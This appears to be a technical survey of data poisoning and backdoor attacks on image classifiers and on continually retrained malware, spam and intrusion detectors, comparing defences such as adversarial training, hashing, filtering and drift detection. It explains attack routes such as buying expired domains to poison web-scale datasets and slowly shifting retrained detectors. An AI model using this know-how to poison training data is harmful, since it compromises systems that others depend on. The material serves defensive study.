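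Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made a street-sign classifier label stop signs with a special sticker as speed limits. The backdoor in their US sign detector survived retraining for another task, and the retrained network's accuracy fell by an average of 25% when the trigger was present. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore inherit its backdoor.

Khan and Abusaqer's white-square backdoor worked on linear classifiers as well as on the random forest. They tested 18 combinations of three classifiers, two datasets, and poison in 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of stamped test images in every combination, and accuracy on clean images fell by more than about one percentage point in only one. Since 5% was enough for near-total success, the experiment doesn't show how little poison an attacker needs.

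### How much the results depend on the setup

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that many published success rates depended on unusual test conditions. They first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then ran a wider set under common rules. No poisoned image could differ from its original by more than 8/255. Each CIFAR-10 figure is an average over 100 trials. In the tests with frozen features, the owner trains only the last layer of an existing network, on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the tests from scratch, 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned.

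| Attack | Near-original conditions | Frozen features, network known to attacker | Frozen features, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
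| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The two polytope attacks surround the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space instead of placing them all on top of it.

The owner's ordinary training choices explained some of the gap. With a standard training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped images, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for convex polytope. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so an attacker who wants a particular car to go unnoticed would struggle if the camera saw it from another angle. Some "clean-label" poison images were also visibly damaged, including an unrecognisable cat.

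Reporting the percentage of poisoned data is not enough to make two poisoning experiments comparable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the percentage at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, attack success rates changed with no consistent trend.

Poisoning is still a concern despite the low figures. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 44% of the time with 250 poisoned images against a network trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The benchmark also leaves out backdoors with wrong labels, which are much easier to plant. Han and colleagues reported a 75% success rate for gradient matching, compared with 26% in the benchmark for the same attack, dataset and amount of poison. One likely reason is that the benchmark averages over three network architectures, two of them unknown to the attacker. An attack that worked 75% of the time on the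 known architecture and never on the others would average 25%.

### The cost of getting poison into a dataset

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do this in practice. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses.

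At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains that each of ten datasets linked to, returned error messages instead of images, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that classifies images by matching them to text. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. Replacing a different 1,000 images made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image more than 90% of the time. They allowed the attacker a budget of $1,000 for this experiment because the attacker can't edit the captions and has to find domains whose captions already suit the attack.

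Datasets built from Wikipedia are vulnerable in a different way because Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month and copies its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and report that six now follow their advice on integrity checks. But a table in the same paper marks eight of the ten as having no cryptographic hashes of the images, and the same is true of three datasets released after the warning. The team searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had used the attack against them. However, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest in which artists uploaded images reading "NoAI" to spoil the training data of future image generators.

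### Why a perturbation test can pass a backdoored model

A 3 × 3 trigger in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image changes only nine of its 1,024 pixels, but it can change each by up to 1.0 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ℓ∞ test at 8/255 can change every pixel, but none by more than about 0.03. The test therefore never includes the trigger unless the original image already looked almost the same in that corner.

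The usual ℓ2 test also misses it, because changing all 27 values in nine colour pixels by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.5 × √27 ≈ 2.6, about five times the standard budget of 0.5.

A test with an ℓ0 budget of nine pixels includes the trigger, but the attack still has to find it. A tester who knew that the trigger was a 3 by 3 patch of pure black and white pixels would have to try 512 patterns in each of 900 positions, or about 460,000 possibilities. If each colour channel can be on or off separately, there are 134 million patterns for each position. A successful attack wouldn't prove that the classifier has a backdoor, since changing a few pixels can also fool an unpoisoned network.

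Targeted poisoning escapes for a simpler reason. It affects one input, and a random sample of test images almost certainly leaves that input out.

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu measured robust accuracy (with PGD at 8/255) and backdoor success on the same networks. They stamped a 3 by 3 patch on 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, all from one class and all with their correct labels.

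| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |

A developer who chose between these networks by robust accuracy would pick the one that an attacker controls almost completely. Formal proofs of robustness don't rule out a backdoor either. Weng and colleagues also used certified training on handwritten digits, and the resulting network had 84.1% certified accuracy, but the backdoor worked on 92.4% of stamped images.

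The choice of test data can also hide a backdoor. If the developer holds out part of the same poisoned collection for testing, some test inputs carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. The classifier outputs that label, and the test counts it as correct.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training changes which clues a network learns from, so it also changes which poisons work. It gives good protection against the small changes that ruin clean accuracy. Suppose an attacker has moved every training image by at most ε. Each original image is then within ε of its poisoned copy, and adversarial training with budget ε teaches the network to give the right label everywhere in that region. Tao and colleagues prove the matching inequality:

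error on clean data ≤ robust error on poisoned data

In CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with PGD on poisoned data had 83% to 87% clean accuracy, depending on the poison, compared with 85% for PGD training on clean data. Ordinary training on the same poisoned data gave 9% to 61%. Adding random noise during training barely helped.

The inequality does not cover robust accuracy after poisoning. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a poison that attacks robust accuracy. The poison strengthens brittle features that already predict the true label, rather than hiding that label.

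The artificial dataset from the argument over accuracy and robustness, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how this works. Each weak feature leans toward the correct class by 0.03. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse that lean, so adversarial training normally teaches the network to ignore the weak features. Suppose the poison adds 0.06 to each weak feature's lean in the training data, raising it to 0.09. An attack during training can then only reduce the lean to 0.03, so the network learns to rely on the weak features. When the network is used on unpoisoned data, the lean is 0.03 again and the attacker can reverse it.

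On CIFAR-10, the poison raised clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1% and lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 35.4%. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the new data had improved the model. A perturbation test can detect this damage if the developer knows roughly what score to expect.

Training with a larger perturbation budget repairs the damage. In the example, a network trained with a budget below 0.09 still relies on the weak features, and Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is always enough. On CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 14/255 brought robust accuracy back to 48.6%, with 80.0% clean accuracy. The attacker also has to poison most of the dataset. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, the same as with no poison.

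A similar attack can reduce certified robustness. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) first tried poison designed against ordinary training. It cut accuracy on the targeted CIFAR-10 class from 93% to 0.4% with ordinary training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when they trained the network on noisy images, as randomised smoothing requires. They then solved the two-level problem for poison that would minimise the average certified radius after robust training. The new poison cut the target class's average radius by more than 30%, even though the changes to the images were too small to see and the labels were correct.

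The certificates for the poisoned classifier are still valid, but they cover smaller changes to an input. A developer could easily overlook this loss in the average certified radius. If all ten classes started with the same radius and only one lost 30%, the average would fall by 3%.

The evidence on backdoors seems to conflict. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training raised backdoor success from 17% to 67% on handwritten digits, from 4% to 65% on ImageNet, and from 64% to almost 100% on CIFAR-10. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success rose from 15% to 89%. Even with a one-pixel trigger, it rose from 31% to 70%. They argue that adversarial training makes the network rely more on features that small changes can't erase, such as a bright patch. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper accepts this explanation but objects to calling the result a trade-off between two kinds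 of robustness. It describes the finding instead as evidence that robust models use different features, and so more readily pick up triggers that match the class label.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite result. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned the backdoor completely, while PGD training kept the backdoor's success rate at 5% or less. At a poisoning rate of 0.05, PGD training left 7% of the training examples misclassified, compared with 2% without poison. This suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned examples.

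Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, explain much of the conflict by varying the budget and the type of change used in training. With a 3 by 3 patch as the trigger on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training made the backdoor stronger as the budget grew to 12/255, at which point the backdoor always worked. At 16/255 the backdoor almost never worked, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training on slightly warped images cut backdoor success from 100% to 3%, with 84% clean accuracy, probably because warping distorts the patch. When the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, warping did not work well, but ℓ∞ training at only 4/255 cut success from 98% to 5%.

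A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined both types of training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97% to 2%, but clean accuracy also fell by 13 points.

| Poison | Measure | Comparison | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 8/255 to every image | Clean accuracy | Ordinary to adversarial training | Rises from 9–61% to 83–87% | Tao and colleagues (2021) |
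| Changes of up to 8/255 that strengthen brittle clues | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training without and with poison | Falls from 47% to 35% | Tao and colleagues (2022) |
| 3 by 3 patch on 5% of images | Backdoor success | Ordinary to adversarial training at 8/255 | Rises from 64% to 99.9% | Weng and colleagues |
| Faint picture blended into 5% of images | Backdoor success | Ordinary to adversarial training at 4/255 | Falls from 98% to 5% | Gao and colleagues |

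These results are compatible because they concern different poisons and different measures. The inequality protects clean accuracy when the poison is no larger than the training budget, so it doesn't apply to a bright patch, which is far larger. The poison that strengthens brittle clues is within the budget, but it harms robust accuracy, and protecting that can require up to twice the budget. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the research as showing that robust models may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Whether they do depends on the trigger and on how the developer trains the model.

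### Checking where the data came from

The most direct defence against a swapped image is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and users discard any download whose hash doesn't match.

Checking images against exact hashes rejects many harmless ones, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release with a copy they downloaded nine months later. About 183 million of its 408 million images had changed noticeably, so an exact check would have rejected at least 45% of the dataset. They found nothing malicious in the sample of domains they examined. Perceptual hashes accept resized images, but an attacker can make a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

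A matching hash also shows only that the file is the one the maintainer collected. It doesn't reveal whether the file was already poisoned by then, as when an attacker submits malware to a public collection.

### Filtering the data

Human inspection works badly against clean-label poisons, which alter an image but keep its correct label. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators looked for poisons from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label ones.

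Automatic filters usually look for training examples that produce unusual activity inside a network. Weng and colleagues tested two well-known filters. When the stamped images had wrong labels and training was ordinary, both filters found every poisoned image on ImageNet at a 5% poisoning rate. When the labels were correct and training was adversarial, they found about half of the poisoned images at a 5% rate and 10% to 13% of them at a 1% rate.

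The second result is close to chance. If 5% of CIFAR-10's images carry the patch and all belong to one class, then half of that class carries it. A filter that removed as many images as were patched, choosing at random from that class, would also find about half of the patched ones. The experiment changed the labels and the training method together, so it doesn't show which change made the filters fail.

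Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, starts from a few training images that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. For each remaining image, it measures the similarity s to every confirmed example and computes

poison score = (sum of e^(τs) over confirmed poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all confirmed examples)

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. Suppose τ is 13 and there are 2 confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images. An image with similarity 0.9 to the poisons and 0.7 to the clean images scores 0.57, so SAGE removes it even though there are far more clean images than poisons.

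With these 22 examples, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons in each of nine tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and 35% to 51% of what it removed was clean. Attack success fell to 5% or less. When the network trained from scratch on gradient-matching poison, a rival filter, EPIC, removed about 40% of the data but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Deleting 40% at random would have removed about 200. Attack success still fell to between 5% and 10% with EPIC, so the number of poisons a filter finds is only a rough guide to how well it protects the network.

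SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet it found 126 of 250 poisons, though this was enough to cut attack success from 30% to 10%. It cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A filter called FLARE cut those rates to 10% or less, but left the classifier with only 46% to 55% accuracy on clean data.

SAGE's hardest requirement to meet is having two confirmed poisons. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector has to examine about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of poisons has to examine more than 1,400. SAGE also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the confirmed ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, but they did not test this, nor did they test what happens when a poison is wrongly confirmed as clean.

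### Searching the trained model for a trigger

A developer who has the model but not its training data can search for a trigger by finding, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to most images. An unusually small patch for one label suggests a trigger. The developer can then stamp that patch on images from every class, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them, which trains it to ignore the patch.

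When Weng and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a simple patch's success rate fell from 100% to 0.1%. A complex watermark across the image was harder to remove and still worked 39% of the time with ordinary training. With adversarial training, the same treatment cut the watermark's success rate from 93% to 1%. Adversarial training can therefore make a backdoor easier both to plant and to remove.

Trigger searches also raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks with no known poisoning. In those trained with small ℓ2 budgets, it consistently found triggers that worked more than 70% of the time and were as small as planted ones. One network trained with a budget of 3.0 still had a trigger that worked 60% of the time. These "natural" triggers are real weaknesses, but finding one doesn't show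 that someone tampered with the data. An unsuccessful search doesn't rule out tampering either, because a dishonest contractor can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects.

### Trial runs with planted poison

A developer can also measure how well the whole process resists known poisons by planting some on purpose:

1. Copy the training data and add a known number of poisoned examples.
2. Run the usual filters, and count the poisons they find and the clean examples they remove.
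3. Train on what is left, with the same code and settings as for the real model.
4. Measure clean accuracy and how often the attack succeeds.
5. Repeat with other targets, triggers and amounts of poison, then delete the trial models.

A poisoning experiment must use the same training method as the model to be released. In Weng and colleagues' experiment with 1% poison, the backdoor success rate was 15% with ordinary training and 89% with adversarial training, so a developer who planned to release an adversarially trained model but tested only with ordinary training would have underestimated the risk.

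Unlike the partition method, which certifies predictions against any poison up to a stated number of examples, a trial tests only the poisons that the developer plants. Its results can also be imprecise, because each training run shows only whether a targeted attack succeeded on its one target. SAGE's best results, 0% success in 20 trials, are compatible with a true rate as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 trials with no successes. Testing a backdoor attack needs far fewer training runs, because the developer can stamp the trigger on thousands of test images and measure the success rate from one run.

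## Security classifiers retrained on incoming data

Developers keep retraining spam, malware and intrusion detectors while they are in use because the data these classifiers receive changes over time (*concept drift*), which makes their training data out of date. Some drift has innocent causes, such as new software releases. Attackers cause much of the rest by rewriting malware until detectors miss it. Retraining restores accuracy, but the new training data may include examples supplied by an attacker.

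### The retraining loop

A *retraining cycle* has six steps:

1. The team deploys the classifier. Evasion happens here. Malware authors often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm, as Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) note in *Trident*.
2. The team collects new inputs from customers, honeypots and public file collections. Poison enters here.
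3. Analysts label some of the inputs. They can't take every file apart, so they often pick those that differ most from the old training data.
4. The team retrains the classifier, either from scratch or starting from the current weights. Any poison now takes effect.
5. The team tests the new version. The test has to repeat old attacks as well as cover new data, because an update can lose robustness that the previous model had.
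6. The new version replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

Evasion can turn into poisoning if the team uses the classifier's own output as training labels to reduce labelling work. A malicious file that the classifier misclassifies as harmless then enters the next training set labelled harmless.

Saul and colleagues measured drift on BODMAS, a public collection of Windows programs dated by when each first appeared. They trained a set of decision trees on the first month's files and tested it on files from the next twelve months. The trees' F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. Averaged over the period, the trees caught 93.6% of malware without retraining and 95.8% with monthly updates, so the updates cut missed malware by about a third.

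Better features can reduce the need to retrain. Saul and colleagues combined the trees with rules about what a program does when it runs, such as which files it deletes. A language model wrote the rules from the first month's malware. The combined detector caught 96.4% of malware with no retraining, and its F1 score was still 0.975 after a year. Retraining less often also gives attackers fewer chances to poison the training data. But the test files date from 2019 and 2020, and the language model is several years newer, so its training data may have included facts about that malware.

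### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

A team can retrain a classifier at fixed intervals or only when a program detects drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared these approaches on 23,190 samples of Android malware from five families. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50. A classifier had to tell two families apart, one of which changed from batch to batch while the other stayed fixed.

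They tried three drift detectors, none of which needs labels. One draws a boundary around a batch and counts how many later samples fall outside it. Another groups the samples into clusters and checks how well separated the clusters are. The third is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. These are the average results for a small neural network, at a typical setting of each drift detector:

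| When the network is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| When the boundary method signals drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| When the clustering method signals drift | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the statistical test signals drift | 93.8% | 69% |

Constant retraining raised accuracy by 14 points. Waiting for a signal before retraining lost two or three of those points but avoided roughly two thirds of the work. The accuracies are optimistic because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples, as they acknowledge. The classifiers also had to tell malware families apart, not separate malware from harmless software.

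The experiment had no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the drift signal. The statistical test compares each batch only with the one before it, so an attacker who changes their malware slowly enough might never set it off, however large the total change. An attacker who has already planted poisoned data could send a burst of unusual files to trigger retraining.

### Early attacks on retrained detectors

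In 2008, Nelson and colleagues used junk mail full of ordinary words to attack SpamBayes, an open-source filter that users retrain on the mail they receive. The user correctly labels the junk mail as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A more focused version used words likely to appear in a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter would block it.

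The *reject on negative impact* defence tests each new message before adding it to the training data. It trains the filter with and without the message and compares the two versions on mail with known labels. If the filter gets 48 of 50 known messages right without the new message but only 41 with it, the defence leaves the new message out. In experiments, this caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary mail. It did not catch the focused attack, because the message that attack was meant to block had not arrived yet and so was not among the known mail. The defence also tests messages one at a time, so it could miss poisoned messages that do damage only in bulk.

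In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a poisoning attack spread over several weeks. The target was a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a large network and retrained every week. To flood one route later without raising an alarm, the attacker added extra traffic to that route, a little more each week. The detector classified each increase as normal, and retraining on it made the detector tolerate larger swings. It would have flagged a sudden increase of the same total size and dropped it from the training data. The researchers countered the attack with a statistical method that gives extreme values less influence.

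### How far slow poisoning can move a detector

Slow poisoning does not always win in the end. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for any input more than a distance r from the centre of its training data, and the team recomputes the centre each cycle from that cycle's data. The clean inputs average to zero. The attacker supplies a share p of the data and places every point at the edge of the accepted region, a distance r beyond the current centre c, always in the same direction. The new centre is

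c′ = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (c + r)

With p = 5%, the centre moves to 0.05r in the first cycle and 0.0525r in the second, and then hardly moves again. With p = 50%, it goes to 0.5r, 0.75r and 0.875r, and approaches r. Setting c′ equal to c gives the point where it settles:

c = pr / (1 − p)

The centre stops moving because the clean data pull it back towards zero each cycle, more strongly the further it has moved. To make the detector accept a malicious input at 1.5r, an attacker has to move the centre by 0.5r, which requires supplying a third of the training data. For an input at 2r, the attacker has to supply half.

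Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the same limit for a detector that updates its centre after every input. They also calculated how far i poisoned points move the centre when the attacker supplies all the new data. The centre moves by i/n radii if the detector averages over a fixed number n of points and drops one whenever a new one arrives, and by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii if it never drops any.

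A detector has to forget old data to keep up with drift, but forgetting reduces the number of poisoned points an attacker needs. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 poisoned points if the detector forgets and about 19,000 if it doesn't. Moving it by five radii takes 5,000 and about 147,000, respectively.

Kloft and Laskov tried the attack on recorded web traffic, using 250 harmless requests as the starting data and real exploits as the inputs to hide. The centre moved about half as fast as predicted, but still in proportion to the number of poisoned requests. The attacker could hide the poison in a part of the request that web servers are supposed to ignore.

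The limit of pr/(1 − p) depends on the team continuing to train on all the clean data. Many detectors discard inputs that raise an alarm. As the centre moves, some clean inputs end up outside the accepted region, the detector discards them, and the attacker's share of what remains goes up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a set level α, the team restores a safe earlier version and stops updating. The centre can then move by at most

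(p + α(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − α))

radii on average. With p = 5% and α = 1%, that is 0.063, compared with 0.053 when the detector discards nothing. To apply the rule, the team needs a supply of inputs that it knows are harmless.

These limits apply to attacks on detectors based on an average, not to backdoors. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor worked almost every time with 5% of the training images poisoned. In this example, poisoning the same share of the data would move the centre by only a twentieth of the radius.

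### Attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together

Many teams have human analysts inspect the inputs that a drift detector ranks as most unusual. An attacker must then evade both the classifier and the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested such attacks on Windows and Android malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their main tests, analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android files. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500.

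The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, trained substitute models on it, and looked for one change that would work on all malware. For Windows files, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, and only by increasing their values.

Without a drift detector, 78% of the Windows malware passed the classifier as harmless when the attack could change each feature by up to a quarter of its range, and all of it passed when the limit was three quarters. CADE, one of the two drift detectors tested, compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures how far the file is from the centre of each class. With CADE added, the attack succeeded less often when the changes were very large, because they produced files unlike anything in the training data and CADE ranked those files as unusual. The other detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file is from the boundary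 between malware and harmless software. A file can be far from the centre of the harmless class and still be well on the harmless side of the boundary, so Transcendent may pass a file that CADE would send to an analyst.

The tester should try changes of several sizes against the whole system, because a medium-sized change may be more effective there than the largest one allowed. A tester who attacks only the classifier would conclude that the largest change is the most dangerous.

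Yang and colleagues also poisoned the retraining data with harmless files that carried the same change and had correct labels. At the smallest limit, 1,000 such files raised the share of Windows malware that got past the classifier from 78% to 86%. At the largest limit, evasion alone already worked every time, so poisoning could not raise the share further.

More poison sometimes made the attack on both detectors less successful. CADE's network must be able to reconstruct each file from a short list of numbers, so it keeps the poisoned files distinguishable by moving them away from the crowded centre of the harmless class. In one small network, malware carrying the trigger was an average distance of 1.15 from that centre after 100 poisoned files and 2.33 after 1,000. In a larger network the distance hardly changed, so a team can't count on this effect for protection. The attacks changed feature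 values without rebuilding working programs, so they show what might get past the two detectors, but an attacker may not be able to build it.

### Adversarial training in monthly updates

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) added adversarial training to a malware detector designed to adapt to drift. The detector learns from labelled Windows files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month, and is trained to represent old and new files in the same way. They updated it five times, from July to November, and tested each version on the following month's malware.

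The detector converts each program into an image and was tested against two attacks. PGD alters the image's pixels without checking that a working program could produce the result. MalGuise edits the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code that does nothing. It checks the detector's score after these edits and keeps the ones that lower it most. The table shows how often each attack got malware past the detector, averaged over the five updates.

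| Adversarial training | PGD at 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

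Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. The improvement from 12.9% to 10.2% is well within month-to-month variation. A team that ran only the standard PGD test would have chosen the detector trained at 8/255, which catches 13 percentage points less unaltered malware than the undefended detector and is hardly better against attacks on real programs.

The detector in the last row is the worst choice despite having the lowest evasion rate for MalGuise, because it misses more than two thirds of unaltered malware. If the evasion rates held for all the malware each detector catches, the undefended detector would stop about 61% of malware under a MalGuise attack, the one trained only on new files would stop 66%, and the one trained on old and new files would stop 30%.

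The real evasion rates may be higher than those in the table. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught, which leaves out borderline cases. MalGuise also evaded a different detector more than 90% of the time, so the 12.9% rate depends heavily on this detector's design.

### Whether unrealistic perturbations protect against real ones

Attacks that produce working malware are slow, so developers would like to train on quick, unrealistic ones instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that PGD produced an altered set of malware features in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edited the malware file took 45 seconds. Generating 10,000 training examples would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with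 the file-editing attack.

They then trained classifiers on each kind of example and attacked them with a realistic method. For text, the unrealistic attack swapped letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was PGD, and the realistic one kept related features consistent with each other.

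| Task | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

For botnet traffic, training on easily generated adversarial examples worked as well as training on realistic ones, even though none of the easily generated examples were valid traffic. For text, they helped only a little, and training on four times as many didn't help further. For Windows malware, they brought little or no benefit.

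Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet data, PGD moved the features in almost the same direction as the realistic attack did. The letter swaps moved text in much the same direction as the synonyms but covered a narrower range. In the malware data, PGD's changes went in a different direction and were much smaller. A developer could therefore make a few hundred examples of each kind and compare their directions and sizes before deciding which to train on.

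Robust accuracy in the botnet experiments counts only botnet traffic, so a detector that labeled everything as botnet traffic would score 100%. On a second botnet, Rbot, the classifier trained with PGD also scored 100%, but it was only slightly better than chance at telling botnet traffic from normal traffic. The Neris detector did well on both measures, so only the Neris result supports the claim. However, that score comes from a single gradient-based attack, and testing with a query-only attack would help check for gradient masking.

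Bostani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, find that the success of adversarial training depends on the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training settings as well as the task. On that view, Dyrmishi and colleagues' poor result for malware applies to the detectors they tested, and another design might gain more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, on a very different detector, PGD training also did not carry over to real changes in malware.

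### Does frequent retraining stop evasion by itself?

An attacker who studies a detector today may face a different one tomorrow. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that this makes evasion much harder, even if the retraining includes no adversarial examples. They retrained three intrusion detectors daily on a mix of old and new traffic. Then they attacked each one using gradients from the current version, from the day before and from two days before. These are the accuracies under PGD:

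| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Attacks using old gradients were clearly less effective. The experiment measures how quickly an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated, but it does not show that retraining made the detectors more robust. An attacker with current gradients might do as much damage on the second day as on the first.

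Accuracy also understates the harm because it counts harmless traffic too. The fully connected network caught every malicious connection before the attack. It missed 50% when the attack used current gradients, 10% when the gradients were one day old and 14% when they were two days old.

The support vector machine's full recovery is hard to explain. Its accuracy returned to exactly its pre-attack level under all three attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy tried, but a linear detector retrained on overlapping data would normally keep similar weights, so the same perturbation should still do some harm. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attacks built on an imperfect copy of the detector still worked well on the real one, and three days of data from one network are not enough to overturn that finding.

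Many attackers don't use gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy consider random padding of network packets the most practical attack on an intrusion detector, though unreliable, and expect retraining to have little effect on it. The MalGuise attack queries whichever version of the classifier is running, so its information is never out of date.

### When to retrain often and when to wait

Frequent retraining is most useful when the data drift quickly and attackers need days to study a detector that they can't query. An intrusion detector inside a company's network comes closer to meeting these conditions than a malware scanner that anyone can download and test. The value of frequent retraining also depends on who supplies the new data. An attacker has little influence over data that the company's own analysts choose and label, but if the data come from a public collection that anyone can add to,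 each update gives the attacker another chance to poison the training data.

In the moving-centre example, retraining more often makes the centre settle sooner but does not change where it settles for a given share of poisoned data. With half the data poisoned, the centre covers 97% of the distance to its final position in five retraining cycles, which take five days with daily retraining or five months with monthly retraining.

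Small batches also make it easier for an attacker to control a large share of the training data. Suppose a detector receives 950 clean files a month and an attacker can submit 50. If the team retrains monthly on that month's files, the attacker controls 5% of the data. If it retrains daily on that day's files alone, about 32 of them clean, the attacker can send all 50 on one day and control 61%. The centre then moves by 0.61r in one daily update, compared with 0.05r in the monthly update.

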